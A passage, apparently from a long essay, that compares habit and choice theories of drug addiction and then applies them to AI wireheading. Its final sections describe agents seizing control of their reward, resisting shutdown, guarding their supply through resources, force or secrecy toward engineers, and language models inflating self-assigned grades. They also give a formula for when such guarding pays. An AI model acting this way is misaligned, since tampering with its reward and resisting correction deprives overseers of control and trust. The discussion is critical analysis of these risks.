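If seeking had become a habit as Everitt and Robbins describe, it should have depended on dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum. The researchers tested this with two doses of flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. They injected it into the dorsolateral striatum in seven rats and into the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, in eight. Both doses reduced seeking when injected into the accumbens core. In the dorsolateral striatum, the higher dose had no effect and the lower dose unexpectedly increased seeking. After weeks of cocaine, seeking still depended on the accumbens core, which usually controls it early on.

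In the experiment, male rats developed addiction-like behaviour with cocaine without an apparent habit of seeking it. This doesn't show that habits are unimportant, because no comparison group took cocaine on the same schedule by repeating one response. The researchers also didn't test whether the rats would stop seeking cocaine if it became less valuable. They ran that kind of test only on 12 other rats, which solved puzzles for sweet pellets and worked less when they were full. When the researchers silenced the tones for a subset of the cocaine rats, seeking fell sharply. They took this as a sign that the rats were attending to the results of their actions, but a defender of habit theory could say that the tones had been triggering the next step.

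One result also does not fit Hogarth's account well. The rats became willing to work harder for cocaine, but the amount they took when it required almost no effort did not change. Hogarth regards that amount, the intensity of demand, as a relatively pure measure of value. By his own measure, the rats did not value cocaine more but were less put off by the effort of getting it. The comparison may be unfair, because a rat that can get intravenous cocaine with almost no effort probably stops when it reaches the level it prefers, however hard it would work to get there.

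### The usual dealer is gone

Suppose a man buys heroin on the same corner every morning, and a friend phones to say the police have arrested his dealer. The two theories make different predictions about what he does next.

In the first case, a man relies only on stored values, which change with experience by the formula given earlier. The stored value is 80 for going to the corner and 15 for calling a second dealer, whom he has tried a few times. The phone call changes neither value, because he has not yet made a wasted trip. With a learning rate of 0.5, each wasted trip halves the value of the corner, from 80 to 40, then 20, then 10, so he goes there three times before he calls the second dealer.

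A planner uses the news at once. He compares his options by their expected value:

E = pV − C − qL

Here p is the chance of getting heroin, V is what the heroin is worth to him beyond its price, and C is the cost of trying, in time and effort. The chance of arrest or robbery is q, and L is how bad that would be. Suppose he rates L at $200, and that V is $25 when he feels fairly well and $80 when he is in withdrawal:

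| Option | p | C | q | E when fairly well | E in withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the old corner | 5% | $5 | 5% | −$13.75 | −$11 |
| Cross the city to the second dealer | 80% | $20 | 2% | −$4 | $40 |
| Ask a friend to share | 40% | $5 | 0% | $5 | $27 |
| Stay at home | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

When he feels fairly well, he asks a friend. In withdrawal, he crosses the city because a more certain supply is now worth the longer trip and the risk of arrest. If heroin were worth only $10 to him, every option would be worse than staying at home. Hogarth's theory is mainly about V, and the example shows that raising V alone can make the same man more active and more willing to take risks.

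Nobody works through a table like this on the way to a dealer, and the numbers are invented, but the example shows that the theories' predictions differ just after the phone call, when both men have the news but no new experience. Both may later end up at the second dealer's door, and someone who saw them only there could not tell them apart. Lipton and colleagues explain that habits take little mental effort, while goal-directed action is flexible but demanding. Even a good planner therefore had little reason to think about alternatives while the usual dealer was still on his corner.

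### Rewards for staying off drugs

If dependent people choose drugs because of what they expect from them, a better alternative should change their choice. Contingency management, a treatment built on this idea, gives patients money, vouchers or prizes for evidence of some behaviour, usually a drug-free urine test. No medication is approved in the United States for stimulant use disorder, and *The path forward for substance use disorder treatment using contingency management* (2025) describes contingency management as the treatment with the most empirical support.

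Rewards have a moderate average effect on abstinence from opioids. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* (2023) cites a meta-analysis that found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations for opioids and 0.42 for drugs in general. Assuming a normal curve again, 0.65 means that a patient offered rewards would do better than a patient not offered them about 68 percent of the time. Among methadone patients, immediate rewards worked better than delayed ones, as expected from research on discounting.

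Results are much less consistent in other groups. For people experiencing homelessness, *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* (2025) found that rewards reduced drug and alcohol problems by 0.49 standard deviations across six studies. But the likely range for a new study ran from a large benefit to a modest harm, and the reviewers had low confidence in four of the six. For cannabis, *The effectiveness of psychological interventions delivered by health professionals* (2026) found almost no difference between rewards and other active treatments at the end of treatment. *Contingency Management for Dually Diagnosed Inpatients with Psychosis* (2024) found no effect on positive urine tests.

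The benefit may outlast the rewards. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other treatments. But shorter programmes seem to have larger effects, which suggests that rewards become less effective as treatment goes on.

Patients' circumstances at the start of treatment also seem to matter. In the small clinic described in *Real‐World Implementation of Contingency Management* (2025), the first 17 people treated for stimulant use averaged 2.2 consecutive weeks of abstinence. Patients who had just left a hospital, residential programme or similar setting averaged 8.3 weeks. They may have been more committed, but they had also got through the first days without the drug before starting, so they could begin earning prizes immediately.

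These trials are good evidence against compulsion in the strict sense, meaning drug use that no consequence can change. They are weaker evidence against habit, because rewards can also build a new habit. A better test would be whether patients cut down after hearing about the prizes but before winning one, because only the expectation of a prize could explain that change. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (2021), which defends the brain disease view, argues that seemingly compulsive behaviour can coexist with sensitivity to other rewards. This is plausible if "compulsive" means that stopping is very hard, but that definition leaves room for a good deal of choice.

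### The argument from remission

The psychologist Gene Heyman made a similar argument from what happens without any treatment. His book *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) reasons roughly as follows:

1. In large American surveys, most people who were once dependent on an illegal drug no longer are, and many stopped by about the age of 30.
2. Most of them stopped without professional treatment.
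3. When people explain why they stopped, they often mention family, money, work or trouble with the law.
4. Behaviour that changes for reasons like these is voluntary.

Remission alone doesn't prove much, because people also recover from many diseases without treatment. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* similarly replies that apparently spontaneous remission does not refute the disease view. Heyman's third step is more important, because a wife's threat to leave may lead a man to quit drugs but would not cure his pneumonia. But people may give tidy reasons afterwards for a change they don't fully understand, and the wife may have made the same threat several times before without effect.

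The surveys probably also make recovery look somewhat easier than it is, because they miss people who have died and are likely to miss many who are homeless or in prison. Patients do much worse, as the relapse rates after detoxification show. Heyman is probably right about most people who have ever been dependent, including the Vietnam veterans, and less right about those who keep returning to clinics.

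Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, add that dependent people have plenty of time to think. Between binges, cocaine users worry about jobs, schools and relatives, and many decide in these calmer periods to seek help or stop on their own. Hogarth's theory explains why such decisions often fail. A man decides to stop when he feels well and the drug is worth little to him, but he has to keep to the decision when he feels terrible and the drug is worth more.

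### Pickard's many explanations

The philosopher Hanna Pickard also rejects the idea that drug users have no choice. According to Publishers Weekly's review (2025) of her book *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026), she opposes a model that makes drug use "a passive, involuntary action". In the book, Pickard argues that people keep using for different reasons. Some use drugs to cope with suffering, and others to harm themselves or even to die. Some are in denial, some struggle with craving and self-control, and some have come to see themselves as addicts. Poverty and other social circumstances also matter, and brain pathology may too.

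In an interview for Philosophy Talk's *What Is Addiction?* (2026), Pickard defines addiction as drug use that persists despite evident and severe harm, so that it "counts profoundly against a person’s own good". She leaves the cause out of her definition and regards this as an advantage, because researchers who define addiction as a brain disease can't then discover whether a brain disease explains it. Over ten years of part-time work in a British clinic for people with personality disorders and complex needs, she also came to think that patients' drug use was not compelled.

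Her explanations show that a goal-directed choice can go wrong at several points. Someone who uses heroin to escape grief values it highly. Someone in denial may value it no more than other people do but underestimate the harm. A person who wants to hurt himself may count the harm as a reason to use. For someone who has been an addict for twenty years, stopping may mean losing most of his friends and his sense of who he is.

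Hogarth's account explains the first of these cases well and the others less well. Adjusting the numbers could make the formula fit all of them, but a formula that fits every case after the fact explains very little. It becomes useful when someone measures the beliefs and values beforehand, and the four people would need different measurements and probably different help. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hogarth accepts that several mechanisms could operate at once and differ between people.

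### Using against one's own judgement

The hardest case for theories of choice is people who sincerely believe they should not use a drug, want to stop, and use it anyway. *Addiction and Moralization* quotes a definition of addiction that includes compulsive drug taking "despite the desire to stop". If choosing means doing what one thinks best, these people don't seem to be choosing to use the drug.

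Hogarth replies that their preference changes. A woman who condemns heroin on Sunday may think on Monday night, in withdrawal, that one more dose is worth it. Her judgement on Sunday was sincere, but by Monday night she no longer holds it. Steep discounting can also cause this reversal as the drug gets closer.

This reply works less well for someone who plans to use while still intending to stop. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* mentions patients who smuggle drugs into treatment despite their intention to quit. Suppose a woman sews heroin into the lining of her bag the night before she enters a clinic. She intends to quit even as she prepares to use. The case is a problem for habit theory too, because the sewing is hard to call a habit if she has never done it before.

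She may want to stop but also fear withdrawal and doubt that the staff will relieve it, so she packs heroin as insurance. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* offers another explanation, that such patients are trying to preserve a way of life that treatment threatens. The smuggling is purposeful under either explanation, and both could be true of her.

A more general reply is that people often choose what they think is worse. Someone can watch television until two in the morning while thinking she ought to go to bed. Her behaviour is goal-directed in the psychologist's sense if it depends on what she expects and currently wants, whether or not she approves of wanting it. This seems right, but it has a drawback for the theory, because the V in the formula then measures how strongly the drug attracts the user, which may differ greatly from how good the user thinks it is. Singer and colleagues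 make a similar suggestion, which they call highly speculative, that their rats may have come to want cocaine more without liking it more.

Some philosophers think this gap is what makes a person addicted. Flanagan (2013), in *The Shame of Addiction*, argues that anyone who could stop simply by deciding to is a heavy user rather than an addict. *Testing and Refining Marc Lewis's Critique of the Brain Disease Model* summarises Anke Snoek's account of a "duress stage", in which a person still has a choice but her values and usual methods of self-control have little effect on it. Snoek's description fits the evidence better, because deciding to stop is often not enough, yet a voucher, a change of surroundings or a daily dose of methadone can make a difference to the same person.

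Researchers could learn more by asking people, just before they take a drug, whether they think taking it is the best thing to do. If most say yes, the changing preferences Hogarth describes explain most of the problem. If many say no and take it anyway, a theory of choice also has to explain why their judgement has so little influence on what they do.

### When planning and habit share the work

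The two systems may control different parts of the same search. *Addiction and the Brain* (Lewis, 2017) describes addiction as repeated, highly motivated pursuit of a goal that produces deep habits. Singer and colleagues also accept that people may consume drugs automatically even though finding them takes flexibility. In the case of the arrested dealer, withdrawal might make heroin the man's goal, and he might choose the second dealer by planning. He could then follow the familiar parts of the route and prepare the injection out of habit.

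A plan can also become partly automatic. Singer and colleagues suggest that their rats may have followed a series of conditional sub-goals, and people can do the same with a rule such as "if he doesn't answer, call his cousin". A person can carry out such a rule quickly, but it still serves a purpose, and he can drop it when he learns that the cousin has moved away.

Mixed accounts are hard to test because almost any behaviour could be some combination of plan and habit. Hogarth warns that researchers don't yet have adequate methods for separating the contributions of different mechanisms. A useful mixed account would have to specify in advance which system controls which part of the sequence. For example, if only drug-taking is habitual, a man who learns that his heroin is worthless might still begin preparing the injection in front of him, but he should not go out to buy more of the same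 batch.

Stress may affect both systems at once. In Hogarth's theory, distress raises the value of the drug. His review also cites several experiments in which stress made people worse at adjusting their choices after a reward had lost its value, so their choices looked more habitual. Someone in bad withdrawal might therefore want heroin more but be less able to think of a new way to get it.

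## What the two accounts imply for an artificial agent that controls its own reward

The stored-value formula that helps explain habits comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a computer program (the "agent") by giving it a numerical reward after its actions. The agent gradually learns to maximize its total reward. Designers choose the reward to stand for something they want, such as a clean kitchen, but the agent receives only the number. An agent is wireheading when it takes control of that number instead of doing what its designers meant to reward.

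Some writers compare a wireheaded machine to a passive drug user and expect it to sit idle. Others compare it to a user who is resourceful in getting drugs, and expect it to work hard to protect its reward.

### Rats, alcohol and a chess robot

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. According to Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan's *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021), the rats pressed up to 1,920 times an hour, about once every two seconds. None of these rats died, but a 1971 study seemed to show that rats would stimulate themselves until they starved. Some neuroscientists now suspect that the current made rats want more of it without giving them any pleasure.

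These rats neglected nearly everything else, but they were not passive. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, adds that they would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, calls drug use, from caffeine to heroin, a classic example of wireheading in humans. He also counts counterfeiting money and cheating in exams as wireheading, because in each case someone gets the reward without doing the work it was supposed to encourage. He later titled a chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) "Wireheading, Addiction, and Mental Illness in Machines".

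Bill Hibbard, another computer scientist, is more careful about the comparison. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) discusses an imaginary device that lets an agent alter what it observes, including its own reward. Hibbard calls this a precise analogy to the rat for agents that learn from reward. The analogy is not precise for agents without a reward signal.

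In a March 2008 talk, the researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal counter of games won (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). If the robot's goal is to make the counter as large as possible, it can increase the counter directly and stop playing, like the rat pressing its lever or "the alcoholic taking a drink". Changing the counter would not help a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

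Omohundro also said that a chess robot would resist being switched off, but for a different reason. It can't win games while it is off, so it would resist even if it never touched the counter. He did not infer from addicts guarding their drugs that a machine would guard its reward.

### The argument for idleness

The writer of a forum question, *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, worries that an advanced AI would soon "brick" itself by working out how to wirehead, then ignore commands and take no interest in anything else. Yampolskiy reports a similar view, on which nobody would have any reason to pay for such machines. The argument needs roughly these steps:

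1. An agent that controls its reward can get as much of it as possible without doing its task.
2. The agent did the task only for the reward and has no other aims.
3. The reward will keep coming without any further effort.
4. So the agent will do nothing more.

The best historical example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. Lenat would leave it running overnight and sometimes find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it made no errors by doing nothing. Lenat fixed this by moving the reward code to where Eurisko could not change it, and Eurisko did nothing to stop him. But Eurisko had no model of Lenat or of what he might do next, so its passivity is little evidence of how a machine with such a model would behave.

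Evidence from heroin clinics supports part of the argument, because patients committed much less crime once they no longer had to pay for the drug. There is much less support for the claim that addicted people have no other aims, since some patients held jobs and Halsted kept working as a surgeon.

We can't infer much about machines from this failure, because people have families, appetites and ambitions before they try heroin, and a program that learns from only one reward may have nothing comparable. Yampolskiy argues that people are less likely to wirehead the more strongly they are committed to a goal, and he gives Gandhi and Mother Teresa as examples. The idea is plausible and fits the experience of former heroin users who had kept strong relationships and found it easier to fill their time, but two examples are weak evidence for it.

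The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the reward will keep coming. Patients in Vancouver went to court when their heroin supply was about to end, and Halsted hid his morphine use for decades. A machine that stopped doing its tasks would probably face a similar threat to its reward sooner, since its owners would want to repair it or turn it off.

### The argument for guarding the supply

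Sandberg and Moynihan suggest that an AI able to administer its own rewards could become a "super-junkie" without the stupor. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that such an agent might put its superhuman abilities into "reducing the risk of future disruption" of its reward. Yampolskiy reports an even more alarming version, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the machine subdues or kills everyone who might interfere. This argument runs as follows:

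1. The agent gives weight to future reward as well as to reward now.
2. Somebody could cut the reward off.
3. The agent can foresee this and knows how to make it less likely.
4. Doing so costs the agent less than it gains.
5. So the agent will protect its reward, if necessary by gaining resources or power over people.

Evidence is mixed on whether dependent people give enough weight to the future. They tend to discount delayed rewards steeply, but the Vancouver plaintiffs pursued a case that took months, perhaps because a steady supply had led them to think further ahead. If a secure supply had the same effect on a machine, the machine would be most likely to plan ahead after it had taken control of its reward. However, people may plan better on a steady supply because they are no longer ill or short of time, and neither reason applies to an ordinary reward-learning agent.

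People also don't always put their drug supply first. Some patients drop out of treatment that provides one, probably in part because they also care about things like dignity and convenience. An agent with only one aim would have less to weigh against its reward, and might protect that reward more stubbornly than any heroin user would protect a supply.

The rats that solved new puzzles for cocaine lend some support to the claim that the agent would know what to do, since they could change their methods. But nobody threatened to take their cocaine away, so they were seeking a supply rather than guarding one. The Vancouver patients are better evidence of guarding, though they had a lot of help. Nothing about them suggests that a person with more power would have attacked the government. The human cases therefore support the idea that an agent might resist losing its reward, but they offer almost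 no evidence that it would kill people to keep it.

The argument doesn't really depend on addiction either, since Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off just to win more games. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about seeking resources intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". That seems fair, and comparing the machine to an addict makes the arguments more vivid but adds little support.

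### An agent that runs on habit

An agent that relies on stored values repeats actions that have brought it reward. Suppose it has found a button that gives it much more reward than its proper task. It will keep pressing the button. If an engineer disconnects it overnight, the agent will start pressing again in the morning, just as the man kept returning to his arrested dealer's corner. It will go back to its task only after several presses bring no reward.

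Such an agent is easy to stop. It has no value stored for a threat it has never met, so it would not hide the button from the engineer or block the door. Tomasik (2014) imagines a simple light-seeking robot pressing itself against a bulb forever, and expects learners of this kind mostly to get stuck and achieve little. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, similarly argues that the reward-learning agents of its time might wirehead but could not protect their own hardware, because they had no model of themselves.

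This reassurance has a limit, because habits can include protective actions. If engineers disconnected the button hundreds of times during training, and the agent sometimes happened to block them and kept its reward, blocking would acquire a high stored value. The agent would then seem to be defending its supply, even though it foresaw nothing. It could hardly learn this from a permanent shutdown, though, because it would never get another try.

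### An agent that plans

A planning agent can act on a warning before it has lost anything. But whether it would take control of its reward in the first place depends on its goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro expected almost all advanced AI systems to protect their measures of performance from corruption. A chess machine that values real victories can predict that it would win fewer games if it changed itself to only increase a counter, so it will avoid that change. According to Tomasik, an agent that judges a change to its goals by its current goals will usually reject the change, whereas one that judges it by the goals it will have afterwards can give itself a perfect score.

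In a 2011 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, Hibbard supports this view by arguing that most people avoid drugs once they understand that drugs would powerfully alter how they evaluate their goals. This fits the Vietnam veterans, many of whom said they avoided heroin at home partly because they feared addiction. It fits less well with people who sincerely want to stop but still arrange their next dose. They seem to have both kinds of goal at once, and a machine with several competing goals might too.

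Yampolskiy doubts that a machine could reliably avoid wireheading. Even if it predicted the effects of changing itself with 99 percent accuracy, he argues, one change in a hundred would be unsafe, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would go wrong almost at once. This overstates the problem, because very few of those decisions would be about changing its goals, and many prediction errors would lead it to reject a harmless change or accept a trivial one. But he is right that a machine with good intentions could still mispredict the effects of a change, just as some people start taking heroin without expecting to become dependent on it.

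### How much protection is worth

The following invented example gives an idea of when guarding a reward would pay. An agent has taken control of its reward and receives 1 at every step. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much as a reward now, and γ is 0.99. At each step there is a risk h that somebody cuts off the supply for good. The value of the supply, V, is the reward now plus the discounted value of still having the supply at the next step:

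V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

If h is 0.01, the supply is worth about 50. Cutting h to 0.001 raises this to about 91. If h is already 0, the supply is worth 100, and protecting it adds nothing.

Guarding may also cost the agent some reward. Suppose it gets nothing while it is reducing the risk from 0.01 to 0.001, and the old risk continues until it has finished. The last column of the table gives the largest number of whole steps it would be willing to spend:

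| γ | Value at h = 0.01 | Value at h = 0.001 | Value at h = 0 | Steps it would spend on protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 | 154 |

An agent that cares mostly about the next few steps would not give up even one reward to make its supply ten times safer, but a far-sighted agent would stop collecting rewards for a long time to do so. The super-junkie therefore has to be unusually patient, whereas people usually think of junkies as impatient. How patient these agents are in ordinary terms depends on how long a step lasts, since 29 steps could take a fraction of a second or a month.

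An agent that controls its own reward might also never stop making its supply safer. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, describes a similar case in which an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still has a reason to become more certain that there are really ten, so it may keep gathering resources.

The agent in the example gives up reward whenever it works on protection. With γ at 0.99, once the risk is below about one in 10,000 per step, removing it isn't worth a single missed reward. But if the agent could improve its defences while collecting its reward, it would have no reason to stop improving them as long as any risk remained. The paperclip maker is in much the same position, because it has no better use for its time.

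The formula leaves out the important possibility that guarding itself creates a threat. An agent that locked out its engineers might alarm them into cutting the power, which would raise h. Secrecy could work better than force for a while, as it did for Halsted, but the engineers would be more suspicious if they discovered it.

### Experiments with artificial agents

The idea for the first of these experiments came directly from addiction research. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model in which the brain learns from the difference between expected and actual reward. Normally this difference shrinks as predictions improve. Redish suggested that drugs such as cocaine produce a surge of dopamine that better predictions can't cancel, so the brain keeps raising the value it assigns to whatever leads to the drug.

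*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) tests a related idea in the video game Snake. The player steers a snake that grows by one square whenever it eats a seed, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" fruit that gave more reward than a seed but made the snake grow much faster, which made the rest of the game harder. In one version, the drug gave 1.5 times the reward of a seed and added four squares, and in another, it gave six times the reward and added eight. In the comparison version, the drug had no effect.

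Agents scored best, on average, when the drug had no effect. When the drug gave a reward, they ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, and Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may just have settled on a mediocre strategy.

The paper also derives a condition that should guarantee addictive behaviour. The version with the sixfold reward doesn't seem to meet it, although the paper says it does. The drug's extra payoff in seeds, divided by γ, has to exceed the number of squares the snake can still fill. With γ at 0.9, the result is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, but there are 60 free squares. Addictive behaviour could still appear, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the experiment didn't test the condition. The snake also never controlled its own reward. It took a large immediate payoff at the expense of later ones, so the study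 is more relevant to short-sighted choice than to wireheading.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026, first released in 2025), Africa and Ting gave agents real control of their reward. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, classifying film reviews and summarising news. One group of models graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. A second group also graded itself, but its reward depended on the true quality of the answers. A third group did no grading.

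On summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, although its true score was about 0.05. Llama models rewarded by an outside measure reached a true score of about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since models whose grades had no effect on their reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55. Controlling the reward raised the overrating to about 0.92. Wireheading did not always displace the task. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about three-quarters of its arithmetic right.

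Africa and Ting also prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent should always choose to manipulate its reward. One assumption is that it can always do so, which gives manipulation a value of 1/(1 − γ). This is the formula above with h = 0, where protection adds nothing. We therefore can't tell from the proof or the experiment whether a model would defend its control over the grades, because neither included a threat to that control.

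In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a reward that should make wireheading less attractive. An agent in a small grid world had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three artificial needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned reward by reducing the sum of their squares. That sum started at 0.75, so the agent could earn at most 0.75 in total from relieving needs. Reaching the goal earned extra reward.

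Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned to reach the goal reliably in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20.

On each of 200 sampled layouts, the agent could have received a reward of at least 1.46 by pressing the reset button once or twice and reaching the goal. The trained agents received about 0.7, so a higher reward from wireheading does not explain this behavior. They usually picked up the key, seldom opened the door, and otherwise wandered almost at random until time ran out, so they were neither idle nor focused on the button. When needs grew slowly, they pressed it less often than if they had chosen actions at random.

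Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that agents acting at random already pressed the reset often enough to keep their needs low, so they had little more relief to gain, and that the frequent small rewards may have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all 20 runs to learn the first task, though Metoyer had predicted that only three would. These agents had no way to steal, borrow or work for another press, so the result does not show that a higher price would cure heroin users.

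The study used one learning method and two simple tasks, so other agents might well do better. It is most useful as a warning about both arguments, which predict an agent's behavior from what would earn it the most reward. The agents in the study failed to learn which behavior that was.

To test whether an agent guards its supply, researchers would need an agent that can lose it. They could give the agent a reset button and a way to keep the button connected that takes effort, then announce that they were about to remove the button. A planner should make the effort as soon as it understands the announcement, while an agent that acts from habit should do nothing to protect the button until it has lost it at least once.

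### Where the comparison is weakest

People can have enough of a drug, and patients in the Canadian trial took far less heroin on average than they were allowed. An ordinary reward-learning agent never reaches a point where more reward stops counting. Tomasik notes that without boredom or diminishing returns, a learner may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or thirst. Yampolskiy describes a scenario in which a machine turns the whole universe into memory to store a larger number as its reward. A heroin patient who has had his dose can turn to other things, so steady doses in clinics don't give us reason to expect restraint from a machine without satiety. Metoyer's agents had a kind of satiety, but it didn't help them do their task.

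Tolerance also has no obvious counterpart in machines. After years of use, heroin may only make a person feel roughly normal, but a reward of 1 is still 1 after a million steps. Yampolskiy says that direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, unlike drugs, does not lead to tolerance. If so, a wireheaded machine is more like Olds's rat than like someone who has used heroin for twenty years.

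Withdrawal probably matters most, because it explains so much of how urgently addicted people seek drugs. An ordinary artificial agent that loses its reward gets zero, the same as if it had never had any, and feels no illness to drive it to look for more. It may still plan to get the reward back, but only because it values the reward.

Designers could give an agent something like withdrawal. The growing needs of Metoyer's agents come close, since an agent loses reward whenever its needs rise. When needs grew four times as fast, the agents pressed the reset about two to four times as often, just as people need a short-acting opioid more often than a long-acting one. An agent like this might have a stronger reason to defend its supply than one that only collects points, but nobody has tested this.

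Finally, a heroin user gets tired, needs food and can die of an overdose. A participant in the online discussion *AGI and Wireheading* suggests that a flood of dopamine interferes with people's normal thinking. If a machine's reward disrupted its thinking in the same way, somebody could turn it off, but a machine that could still think clearly could take control of its off switch.

The evidence on opioids gives little support to the reassuring idea that reward makes its user passive, even for people, since many can still concentrate and work after a dose. Reward might not sedate a machine, and unlike a heroin user, a machine could guard its supply without stopping to sleep.
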